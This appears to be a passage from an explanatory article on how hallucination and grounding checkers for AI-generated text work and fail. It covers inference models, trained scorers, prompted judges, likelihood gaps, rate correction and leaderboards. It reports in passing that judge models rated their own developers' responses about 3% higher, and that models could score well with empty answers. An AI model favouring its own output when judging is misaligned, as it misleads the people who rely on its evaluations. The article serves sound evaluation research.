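These models are small and take little compute to run, but they often predict a contradiction when the two texts describe different things. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the training data, because the annotators assumed that premise and hypothesis describe the same situation. In one example, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, although the sentences conflict only if they describe the same event. A model trained on such examples might predict that "The neighbour below has heating" contradicts "The heating is off".

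Chen, Malaviya and colleagues tested a widely used inference model based on RoBERTa by pairing claims from fact-checking datasets with sentences from Wikipedia pages about other subjects. The model predicted many more contradictions than entailments. The team then labelled 1,143 pairs for which it had predicted one or the other. In 905 of them the sentence had no bearing on the claim, and in 135 it was unclear whether the two texts referred to the same thing. Only 66 were real contradictions and 37 were real entailments.

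A second model, T5-large, trained on five standard datasets, found 92% of the 66 contradictions, but only 16% of its contradiction verdicts were right. Removing training pairs with few words in common raised that share only to 20%. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose model prompted with eight examples, found 59% of the contradictions, and 37% of its contradiction verdicts were right. These figures exaggerate how often such models fail on ordinary notes, because the test pairs came from one inference model's positive verdicts on mostly irrelevant text.

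This error becomes more likely as the context grows, because each added sentence could trigger a false contradiction. If an irrelevant sentence has a 2% chance of triggering one, and the errors are independent, a claim checked against 4 such sentences has an 8% chance of a false contradiction, and a claim checked against 15 has a 26% chance. An evaluator who keeps the highest contradiction probability could therefore find more contradictions when the tenant supplies longer notes, even if the letter has not changed.

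### Trained consistency scorers

A trained consistency scorer reads a source and a text and returns one number for how well the source supports the text. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, developed one called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). Its scores range from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated. Other scorers include AlignScore, trained on several tasks that involve comparing texts, and MiniCheck, trained partly on errors that GPT-4 generated.

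A single number is convenient, but the tenant can't tell from it whether a claim contradicts the notes or goes beyond them. Summaries scoring 0.51 and 0.99 also both pass the 0.5 cut-off, despite the large difference between them. And if the scorer processes a whole letter at once, one wrong detail among many correct ones may not bring the score below 0.5.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares HHEM with other checkers on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of bad texts that the checker flags) and specificity (the share of good texts that it leaves alone). A checker that guesses, or always gives the same verdict, scores 50%.

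HHEM-2.1-Open, the version that Vectara has released, has only 110 million parameters. It averaged 65.8% when it checked whole summaries and 67.1% when it checked their claims one at a time, but the effect of splitting summaries into claims varied widely between datasets. Splitting raised the score from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench, a set of difficult summaries, and lowered it from 69.4% to 60.9% on summaries of meetings. The best of the trained scorers in the comparison, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, averaged 73.5% on whole summaries.

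### Prompted language models

The evaluator can also give a general-purpose language model, known as a judge, the source, the text and instructions, and ask for a verdict. A judge can read the whole context at once, combine facts from different places, use separate labels for contradicted and unsupported claims, and explain its choice. Tamber and colleagues got their best average without worked examples, 77.4%, by prompting GPT-4o. This is better than HHEM but still means many wrong verdicts. Results also depended on the prompt. The open model Qwen-2.5 72B averaged 67.4% with one prompt for judging whole summaries and 75.3% with another.

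Inference models and prompted judges can disagree completely about which system is best and which is worst. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) tested six systems that explain why a shopper might like a product. It extracted short statements from Amazon reviews and measured how far these supported the statements in each generated explanation, once with Llama-3.1-8B as a judge and once with an inference model based on DeBERTa. For mobile phones and accessories, the judge ranked XRec first, with 32% support, and NRT last, with 11%. The inference model ranked NRT first, with 25%, and XRec last, with 10%.

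Kabongo and Guigue attribute the disagreement to how much text each checker was given. The inference model compared single statements with each other, while the judge compared each statement with the full reference explanation. They found the judge's results more stable, but stability doesn't show which ranking is right. That would take human verdicts on the same statements. Despite the disagreement, both checkers gave all six systems low scores.

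They also subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. XRec's score for mobile phones was negative, which they interpret as more contradiction than entailment. But an inference model that predicts contradictions between unrelated statements could produce the same result, for instance if the review praised the battery and the explanation discussed the case.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

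A judge's verdict should not depend on how the evaluator phrases the question. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) took established judge prompts and used Claude 3 Opus to write four paraphrases of each. Human reviewers confirmed that the paraphrases described essentially the same task. Five models then acted as judges with every version of each prompt: GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

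Repeating an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across paraphrases, the average over all tasks was only 0.40. Groundedness, which the judges rated from 1 to 5, was the most stable task, with an average of 0.69, but the models varied widely:

| Judge | Agreement on groundedness across paraphrases (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.90 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 |
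| GPT-4o | 0.55 |

Ten human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80 across the tasks they rated. Kimi-K2.5 was therefore at least as stable on groundedness as people were on this mix of tasks, while GPT-4o was much less stable. The judges ran at a temperature near zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output almost every time. At a temperature of 0.7, kappa was only 0.39 even when the prompts were identical, so an evaluator should keep the temperature low.

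Rewording can also change which system appears best. When judges rated the correctness of answers to SQuAD v2 questions, 43% of the positions in a ranking of four models changed from one paraphrase to another, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. The ranking never changed in one set of dialogues. Subasic and colleagues did not run this ranking test on groundedness.

Their remedy is to use several paraphrases and accept a score only if more than half of them produce it. This improved the correlation with human scores on all three datasets where they could test it. However, in 41% of cases with more than two possible scores, no score had a majority. When they used the average score for those cases, the results were worse than simple averaging on two of the three datasets. Much of the improvement may therefore come from leaving out the hard cases.

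Raw agreement is a poor test of stability when contradictions are rare. If two versions of a prompt each flag 2% of claims and never flag the same one, they still agree on 96% of claims. The evaluator should compare which claims each version flags.

### Comparing likelihoods with and without the context

The last type of checker uses a language model's token probabilities instead of asking for a verdict. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Removing the notes should make a sentence's tokens less probable if the sentence depends on the notes, but should change little if the writer made the sentence up.

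Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, applied this idea to individual sentences. Earlier work had mostly used it to score whole answers. The procedure takes a finished answer and has a scoring model, which need not be the model that wrote it, read the answer twice, once with the full context and once without it. For a sentence $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, the score is

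$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\log\frac{p_{\text{with}}(t)}{p_{\text{without}}(t)}$$

where $p_{\text{with}}(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ given the context and the part of the answer before it, and $p_{\text{without}}(t)$ is its probability given that part of the answer alone. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two log-probabilities. A small gap makes the sentence suspicious. Suppose the tokens of "A three-month-old baby lives here" have an average log-probability of −0.8 with the notes and −2.3 without them. The gap is 1.5, so the notes make each token about 4.5 times as probable on (geometric) average. If the averages for "I have already telephoned you twice" are −1.6 and −1.7, the gap is only 0.1, and the checker would flag the sentence at any cut-off between 0.1 and 1.5.

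Bouke used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the gap ranks sentences. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is chance. The six scoring models were Qwen2.5 in three sizes, SmolLM2, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They reached AUCs of 0.717 to 0.745 on RAGTruth, a benchmark of summaries, texts written from data, and answers to questions. The largest Qwen model did best, but its AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.690 when each sentence was scored by the gap of its whole answer.

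The study also ran the other types of checker on the same sentences, which makes the results directly comparable:

| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap, 14B scoring model | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Inference model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Prompted 14B judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

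The prompted judge was the most accurate on all three benchmarks. The gap's advantages are that it needs no training and little computation. With the 1.5B scoring model, it used about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation and reached an AUC of 0.717 on RAGTruth. Bouke recommends the gap for choosing which sentences a person should read first, not for rejecting text automatically.

A supported sentence can have a small gap if the model learned the fact in training, because the model then gives it a high probability even without the source. Bouke suggests this as one reason for the weak results on short factual answers. An invented sentence on the same topic as the source can have a large gap, because the source makes the sentence's vocabulary more probable. The gap is also a poor guide to a single wrong detail. In "The heating in my third-floor flat has been off since 3 November", the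 notes make most of the tokens more probable, which could mask the effect of the wrong word, "third". The method also does not label contradictions separately.

### Why contradictions are harder to detect

A checker finds support for a claim by locating a passage that states or implies it. To find a contradiction, it must also establish that the passage and the claim are about the same thing at the same time. For example, "The flat has heating" contradicts "The flat has no heating" only if both describe the same flat on the same day.

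People also find it hard to tell contradiction from neutral. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues analysed sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and calculated the correlation between votes for each pair of labels. A correlation of −1 would mean that annotators separated two labels perfectly. In one dataset the correlation was −0.73 between entailment and contradiction and −0.63 between entailment and neutral, but only −0.08 between contradiction and neutral. Annotators separated these last two labels better when the sentences clearly referred to the same thing. Models trained on human labels show a similar weakness even on standard test data. The largest T5 model in the study had an F1 score of 94% for entailment and 88% for contradiction. F1 combines precision, the share of a checker's positive verdicts that are right, with recall, also called sensitivity.

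Contradictions are also rare, which leaves little data for training or testing. For *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare the sentences of 700 human-written answers with the sentences of the documents those answers cited, and label each pair as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Two annotators worked independently, and a third settled the 7.3% of cases where they disagreed. The annotators found 4,565 supporting pairs but only 94 contradicting ones, so Chu and colleagues had other annotators write 3,246 more contradictions and added them to the sources.

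Some of the added contradictions were explicit, such as a negation or a changed fact, and others were implicit, meaning they required inference to detect. With seven examples in its prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 90% on the explicit contradictions and 62% on the implicit ones. Qwen3-235B scored 91% and 81%. In the tenant's letter, "The flat is on the third floor" would be an explicit contradiction. "We live directly under the roof" would be an implicit one if the notes mentioned a neighbour above.

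The eTracer checker reads the whole answer and all the source sentences together, then labels every answer-source pair in one pass. It scored 89% for contradictions, against 70% for a model with the same architecture and training data that saw each pair in isolation. For support, its advantage was only about three points. This suggests that detecting a contradiction often depends on the surrounding sentences, which may show, for example, whose heating a sentence is about.

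eTracer's score for contradictions was higher than its score for support, 76%, which seems to reverse the usual order of difficulty. But people had written about 97% of the benchmark's contradictions deliberately, and such errors may be easier to find. The test set contained only 24 natural contradictions. eTracer found 18 of them and the model that read isolated pairs found one.

### Showing readers the contradicting evidence

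Chu and colleagues also tested whether separate labels help readers. They gave 30 people recruited online 15 answers each, along with the sources. Participants decided whether to include each of 35 sentences as written. Fifteen sentences had only supporting evidence. The other twenty also had contradicting evidence, so including one of them meant ignoring a conflict. Each participant worked under three conditions, with different answers in each. The highlights came from human labels, not from eTracer, so the experiment tested the value of correct labels and not the checker's accuracy.

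| What readers saw | Share of conflicting sentences they rejected |
|---|---|
| Source without highlights | 27.9% |
| Supporting evidence highlighted | 23.4% |
| Supporting and contradicting evidence highlighted | 51.9% |

The difference between the last two conditions is large and statistically significant ($p = 0.0003$). Highlighting only support may have given readers false confidence, but the difference between 23.4% and 27.9% could easily be due to chance. Readers who saw both kinds of evidence still accepted almost half of the conflicting sentences. Some may have noticed the conflict but judged the supporting evidence stronger, so the figures don't purely measure whether readers saw the contradiction.

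### FaithBench and borderline cases

Researchers usually measure a checker's accuracy by comparing it with human labels, but experts disagree about those too. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had 11 annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, label 660 summaries of 66 short passages. Ten models wrote one summary of each passage: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini, Command-R and Mistral-7B. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", the annotators could choose two labels for borderline cases:

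- *Benign* means that the passage doesn't support the statement, but common knowledge or reasoning does, and a reader would accept it. In the tenant's letter, "Young babies need a warm room" might qualify.
- *Questionable* means that people could reasonably disagree about whether the statement is a hallucination at all. "The flat is cold" might qualify, since the notes say only that the heating is off.

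When annotators worked alone in the first round, agreement could be as low as chance. After they discussed their disagreements, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, reached 0.75 for summaries labelled consistent or unwanted. It was 0.58 when benign cases were counted as consistent and questionable ones as a third category.

Counting these borderline cases as hallucinations can change which model appears more faithful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest share of summaries with unwanted hallucinations, at 49%. When benign and questionable hallucinations were also counted, its share rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh. A checker that follows the source strictly would penalise the model for additions that many readers would welcome.

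No automated checker did well on these summaries. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, 58%, and HHEM-2.1-Open scored 51%. But Bao and colleagues had selected passages on which five checkers, including HHEM-2.1-Open, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, often disagreed. When checkers disagree, some must be wrong, so the benchmark measures how they perform on hard cases and is a poor guide to their average accuracy.

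FaithJudge, a method developed by Tamber and colleagues, checks a summary by prompting a judge model with other summaries of the same article, in which annotators have marked the hallucinations. In a test on an expanded FaithBench of 750 summaries, each prompt included the article's nine other labelled summaries. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% for the best method without such examples. GPT-4o reached 80% and Llama 3.1 8B only 61%, so the method still needs a capable judge model.

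Both figures leave out the borderline cases. The FaithJudge result is based on the judge flagging 81% of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagging 13% of 203 consistent ones. Among the borderline cases, it flagged 40% of the benign summaries and 57% of the questionable ones. The method suits a leaderboard that reuses the same articles. It would be much less practical for a tenant's letter, because someone would first have to label several other letters written from the same notes.

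### TRIVIA+ and long contexts

FaithBench's passages are short, mostly between 106 and 380 words. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark with longer contexts that average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000. It has 3,224 answers from three models: Gemma-7b, Mixtral 8x7b and a commercial model from 2024 that could not be named for legal reasons. About 35% of the answers contain a hallucination.

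Long contexts made the task hard for the 18 annotators. After two rounds of training, they were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed. Each sentence therefore received up to six votes. An answer counted as unfaithful if annotators judged any of its sentences to be contradicted by the context or not mentioned in it.

The best checker on TRIVIA+ was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt. Its F1 score was 0.69: it found 82% of the unfaithful answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were unfaithful. Adding examples, optimising the prompt automatically and training Mistral-7B for the task did no better. All the checkers did worse on long contexts. Claude's F1 fell from 0.72 for contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 characters to 0.62 for longer ones, and the trained Mistral-7B's fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

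A checker can look much better than it is when a model wrote the benchmark's errors on request, or when the labels come from a model that makes the same mistakes as the checker. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues also trained and tested Mistral-7B on HaluEval, whose hallucinations were written this way, and it scored 0.996. They then replaced TRIVIA+'s human labels with verdicts from a prompted model. A judge with a similar prompt scored 0.93 against those verdicts but 0.69 against the human labels.

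### When contradictions are rare

Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model writes 10,000 claims and 2% of them contradict the notes. The checker has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 160 of the 200 contradictions. Its specificity is 97%, so it also wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800 claims, or 294.

| | Contradicted | Not contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
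| Flagged | 160 | 294 | 454 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,506 | 9,546 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The checker flags about 4.5% of the claims, more than twice the true rate, and only 160 of its 454 flags, or 35%, are right. When errors are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real errors, which is known as the base-rate problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on TRIVIA+ imply a specificity of about 71%. With that specificity and the same sensitivity, only about 5% of flags would be right if 2% of the items were bad.

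The uncorrected rate also understates improvements. If a model's contradictions fell from 2% of claims to 1%, the share of flagged claims would fall only from 4.5% to 3.8%. The checker would still flag 3% of the claims from a model that never contradicted its notes.

### Correcting the rate

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. Let $\theta$ be the true contradiction rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity, $q_0$ the specificity and $p$ the share of claims that the checker flags. The flags consist of real contradictions and false alarms:

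$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, this is $(0.0454 + 0.97 - 1)/(0.97 + 0.80 - 1) = 0.0154/0.77$, which recovers the true rate of 2%. The formula corrects the overall rate, but it doesn't show which of the 454 flags are right.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. With the same 4.54% of claims flagged, a specificity of 98% would give a corrected rate of 3.3%, 96% would give 0.7%, and 95% would give an impossible negative rate. The correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it would be only about 0.15 for GPT-4-Turbo on FaithBench, and any error in the numerator would grow more than sixfold.

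To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of claims that the checker has also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

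Here $n$ is the number of claims that only the checker judged, $m_1$ is the number of human-labelled claims that are contradicted, and $m_0$ is the number that are not. When $n$ is very large, the first term is close to zero. At a true rate of 2%, the last term is small because $\theta^2$ is 0.0004. Nearly all the uncertainty then comes from the $m_0$ claims, which determine the specificity.

With the example's error rates, a random sample of 200 human-labelled claims gives a 95% interval of about 3.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which is wider than the rate itself. Narrowing the interval to one point on either side takes about 2,000 labelled claims. It takes more if the claims come from the same few letters, because claims in the same letter are not independent.

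But if people label a random sample and ignore the checker, about 750 claims give the same precision. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected rate beats human labels alone. Its advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50%. At a true rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%, the checker would need a specificity slightly above 99% for the corrected rate to have any advantage.

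Another method, PPI++, would need about 550 labelled claims in the example, instead of about 750. It starts from the contradiction rate that people found in their sample, then adjusts that rate according to whether the checker flagged a larger or smaller share of claims in the whole set than in the sample. It weights the adjustment to minimise the estimate's variance. However, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out, PPI++ needs new labels for each model under evaluation. The Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse one set of labels if the checker makes errors at the same rates on every model's output.

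*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to a different task, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity was 97%. The specificity estimate is based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the true value could plausibly be from about 91% to 99%. A sample of this size would be far too small to measure a contradiction rate of 2%.

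The correction remains valid if the true contradiction rate changes, but not if the checker's error rates change. This is a serious problem for comparing short and long contexts, because the TRIVIA+ results suggest that checkers make more mistakes on long ones. An evaluator comparing the two should therefore label a separate sample of claims for each context length and correct each contradiction rate using the checker's sensitivity and specificity at that length.

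## What benchmarks and audits report

In 2025, evaluators reported three failure rates for GPT-5 on tasks with supplied documents: 1.4% on the original version of Vectara's summarisation leaderboard, more than 10% on the new version, and about 30% on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark built at Google. The rates differ because the tests use different documents, count different things as failures and rely on different checkers.

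### How FACTS Grounding works

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the benchmark in January 2025. Outside contractors wrote 1,719 requests, each with a document from the web and an instruction to answer from that document alone. In one, the model gets a text about robots that clean skyscraper windows and has to explain how the robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. Other requests are for a summary or a rewritten document. The team published 860 requests and kept 859 private. Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, holds the private ones and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

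The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long but average only 2,500, or roughly 1,900 words, so the score mostly reflects how models handle a few pages of text. Jacovi and colleagues also excluded requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, which removes many of the inferences that are hardest to classify as supported or unsupported.

Scoring has two steps. First, judge models check whether a response is eligible, meaning it addresses the request. Without this step, a model could score well with safe but empty answers. If the user asks why a company's revenue fell, for example, "The company faced challenges in Q3" is grounded but doesn't explain the fall. Second, the judge models check whether every claim in the response is grounded in the supplied material. Greetings and other sentences that need no support don't count against the response, but a single ungrounded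 claim fails it.

For response $i$, let $e_i$ be 1 if the response is eligible and 0 if it isn't, and let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if judge $j$ finds all of it grounded and 0 otherwise. With $N$ responses and $J$ judges, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\, g_{ij}$$

All the letters to the landlord quoted earlier would fail. Even the fuller letter, which has a claim support rate of 90%, gives the wrong number of radiators and an age for the boiler that isn't in the notes. If the model corrected those two details, the letter would pass the grounding step, but it still wouldn't mention the baby.

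The eligibility step would probably not catch that omission. In the first version, its judges saw only the user's request, because they agreed better with human labels that way, so they had no information about the baby in the notes. The judges also missed most of the ineligible responses in a test of 450 responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 37% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26% and GPT-4o 19%. The benchmark disqualified a response only if all three agreed, so the combined check could have caught at most 19% in that test. Disqualification lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points, enough to swap the top two.

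The score also doesn't separate contradictions from unsupported claims. Two of the three judges used a prompt that made this distinction for each sentence. In its example, where the text describes apples as red and bananas as yellow, "Bananas are green" is contradictory and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues counted both kinds as failures and published only the combined result.

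### New judges, lower scores

In the first version, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental scored highest, at 83.6%, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored lowest, at 61.7%. These scores are averages across three judges, which disagreed widely. On the public requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69% of o1-preview's responses, while GPT-4o passed 50%. The judges were also among the models under test, and models rated their own responses about 3% higher on average than those of other models.

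Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for each judge, with very different results. With one prompt, GPT-4o accepted 98% of the responses that people had labelled as ungrounded, compared with 32% for the prompt the researchers chose.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, released the second version in December 2025. They kept the requests, revised the judges' prompt, and replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. To choose the new judges, they compared several models with human labels on 320 responses. Their published precision and recall figures are enough to work out how many responses each judge accepted:

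| Judge | Version | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses caught | Share of all responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 99% | 15% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | First | 88% | 29% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 79% | 28% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 83% | 49% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | Second | 73% | 68% | 64% |

The new judges caught far more ungrounded responses, but GPT-5 also rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones. People accepted 79% of the 320 responses, while the old judges accepted 86% on average and the new ones 70%. The first version therefore probably overstated how often models stay grounded, and the second probably understates it.

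Replacing the judges would therefore lower a typical score by about 16 points, even if the responses stayed the same. The two papers have no tested model in common, but LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects benchmark results, lists what appear to be first-version scores for two newer models, 87.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their second-version scores are 74.2% and 69.9%, or 14 and 15 points lower. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro score is for a preview release. Still, the drops are close to what the change of judges would produce, so they aren't evidence that models became less grounded during 2025.

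The errors in the table also limit how high a model can score. If the new judges made the same errors on a model whose responses were all grounded, that model would score only about 78%. In March 2026, Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that GPT-5.2 led the grounding leaderboard with 76.17%, which may be close to the highest score these judges would give.

This limit is approximate, because the judges' error rates can't be the same for every model. At the rates in the table, a model with no grounded responses would score about 42%, but o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. The judges must have flagged a larger share of these models' ungrounded responses, rejected more of their grounded ones, or disqualified many as ineligible.

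### Second-version results

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models on four benchmarks. Besides grounding, they tested recall of facts without any source, answers found with a search tool, and answers about images. These are the results for nine of the models on the first three, with 95% intervals for grounding:

| Model | Grounding | Recall from training | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 | 63.2% | 63.9% |
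| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% ± 3.3 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% ± 2.3 | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 | 43.2% | 62.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 | 57.1% | 74.8% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% ± 3.0 | 20.5% | 66.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is larger than sampling error would explain, but the next three models are too close to rank. Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

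Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored the same on grounding, although Gemini 3 Pro recalled more than twice as many facts. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between grounding and recall is only 0.28, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between grounding and search is 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, ranked second for grounding and last for search.

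Scores on the grounding test are only weakly linked to scores on the search benchmark, although a model with a search tool also works from supplied text. Each search question has one short correct answer, such as the month in which a regulator approved a drug's special status, so success depends mainly on finding the right page and combining facts from several pages. An invented detail elsewhere in the response need not lower the model's score, whereas in the grounding test it would make the response fail.

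Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on the leaderboard with an average of 68.8% across all four benchmarks, but three models scored higher on grounding. The grounding column is therefore more useful than the average for choosing a model to write from notes.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's test covers only summarisation. The prompt instructs each model to summarise an article in at most a fifth of its length, using only the article and making no inferences. A commercial version of HHEM, Vectara's consistency scorer, then scores each summary as a whole. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

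The original dataset had 1,000 articles, and by 2025 the leading models' scores had clustered near the top. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported hallucination rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. With 1,000 articles, that difference is less than one summary. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of 1.4% extends about 0.7 percentage points on either side, so the data don't show which model hallucinated less.

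Vectara replaced the dataset in late 2025, partly because of the bunching. The new one has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. One simple article describes a person's panic attacks, while a complex one, from a technical manual, explains which pins on a chip determine how a device starts up.

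Rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Within the new dataset, rates were higher for complex articles and tended to be higher for long ones.

Vectara changed the prompt when it changed the articles, so harder articles, the obvious explanation, may not account for the whole rise. The checker may also have made more mistakes on the longer articles, as on TRIVIA+, so it isn't clear how much of the rise comes from the models.

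### Reasoning models

Vectara noted that models that reason at length before answering had high hallucination rates. It had seen the same pattern on the original dataset. Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* reported a rate of 14.3% for DeepSeek-R1, much higher than that of its non-reasoning predecessor. Reasoning models may be adding their own conclusions, which Vectara's prompt forbids, but this is only a guess because the hallucination rates don't distinguish between claims a model inferred and claims it made up.

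Other results make it doubtful that reasoning itself is the cause. On the same original dataset, TechRadar reported a rate of 0.8% for the reasoning model o3-mini, the lowest of any OpenAI model. Results on FACTS Grounding are also mixed. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini came last in the first version, and o3 and o4-mini came last in the second. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which also reason before answering, came first and third. In these data, the differences between reasoning models are larger than any general effect of reasoning, so how a developer trained a particular model probably matters more.

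### Why the leaderboards rank models differently

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard, but LLM Stats lists it below both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Grounding. These rankings could both be right because the tasks differ. Vectara limits summaries to a fifth of the original's length, which gives a model few chances to add anything, while FACTS Grounding requires long responses to varied requests.

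Length matters even more when a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. GPT-5 failed about 30% of FACTS Grounding requests. If each response had 20 claims and errors were independent, an error rate of 1.8% per claim would produce that result. At the same rate, 83% of responses with 10 claims would pass, compared with 48% of those with 40.

A terse model can thus outrank a more careful one that writes more. In practice errors cluster, which would reduce the effect. Vectara's method is less sensitive to single errors because HHEM scores the summary as a whole. Vectara also publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which helps readers see whether a low rate goes with short output.

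The choice of checker can favour some developers' models. The four highest grounding scores in the second version of FACTS went to models from Google and OpenAI, which also made the two judges. If the judges still favour their own responses by about 3%, that could reorder the three models that scored between 69.0% and 69.9%, but it would not explain the gap of almost 7 points between them and Claude Opus 4.5. The two lowest scores went to OpenAI models, so the judges did not favour everything from the two companies. Vectara avoids this problem by using its own scorer. FaithJudge, which shows its judge other labelled summaries of the same article, has a separate leaderboard that also covers question answering and texts written from data.

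How a benchmark treats refusals can also change its ranking. FACTS Grounding counts a response that doesn't address the request as a failure, while Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports the share of articles each model summarised. Vectara's published top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. Even among these models, one that summarised exactly 95% and had a hallucination rate of 3.3% would have a failure rate of 8.1% if refusals counted as failures.

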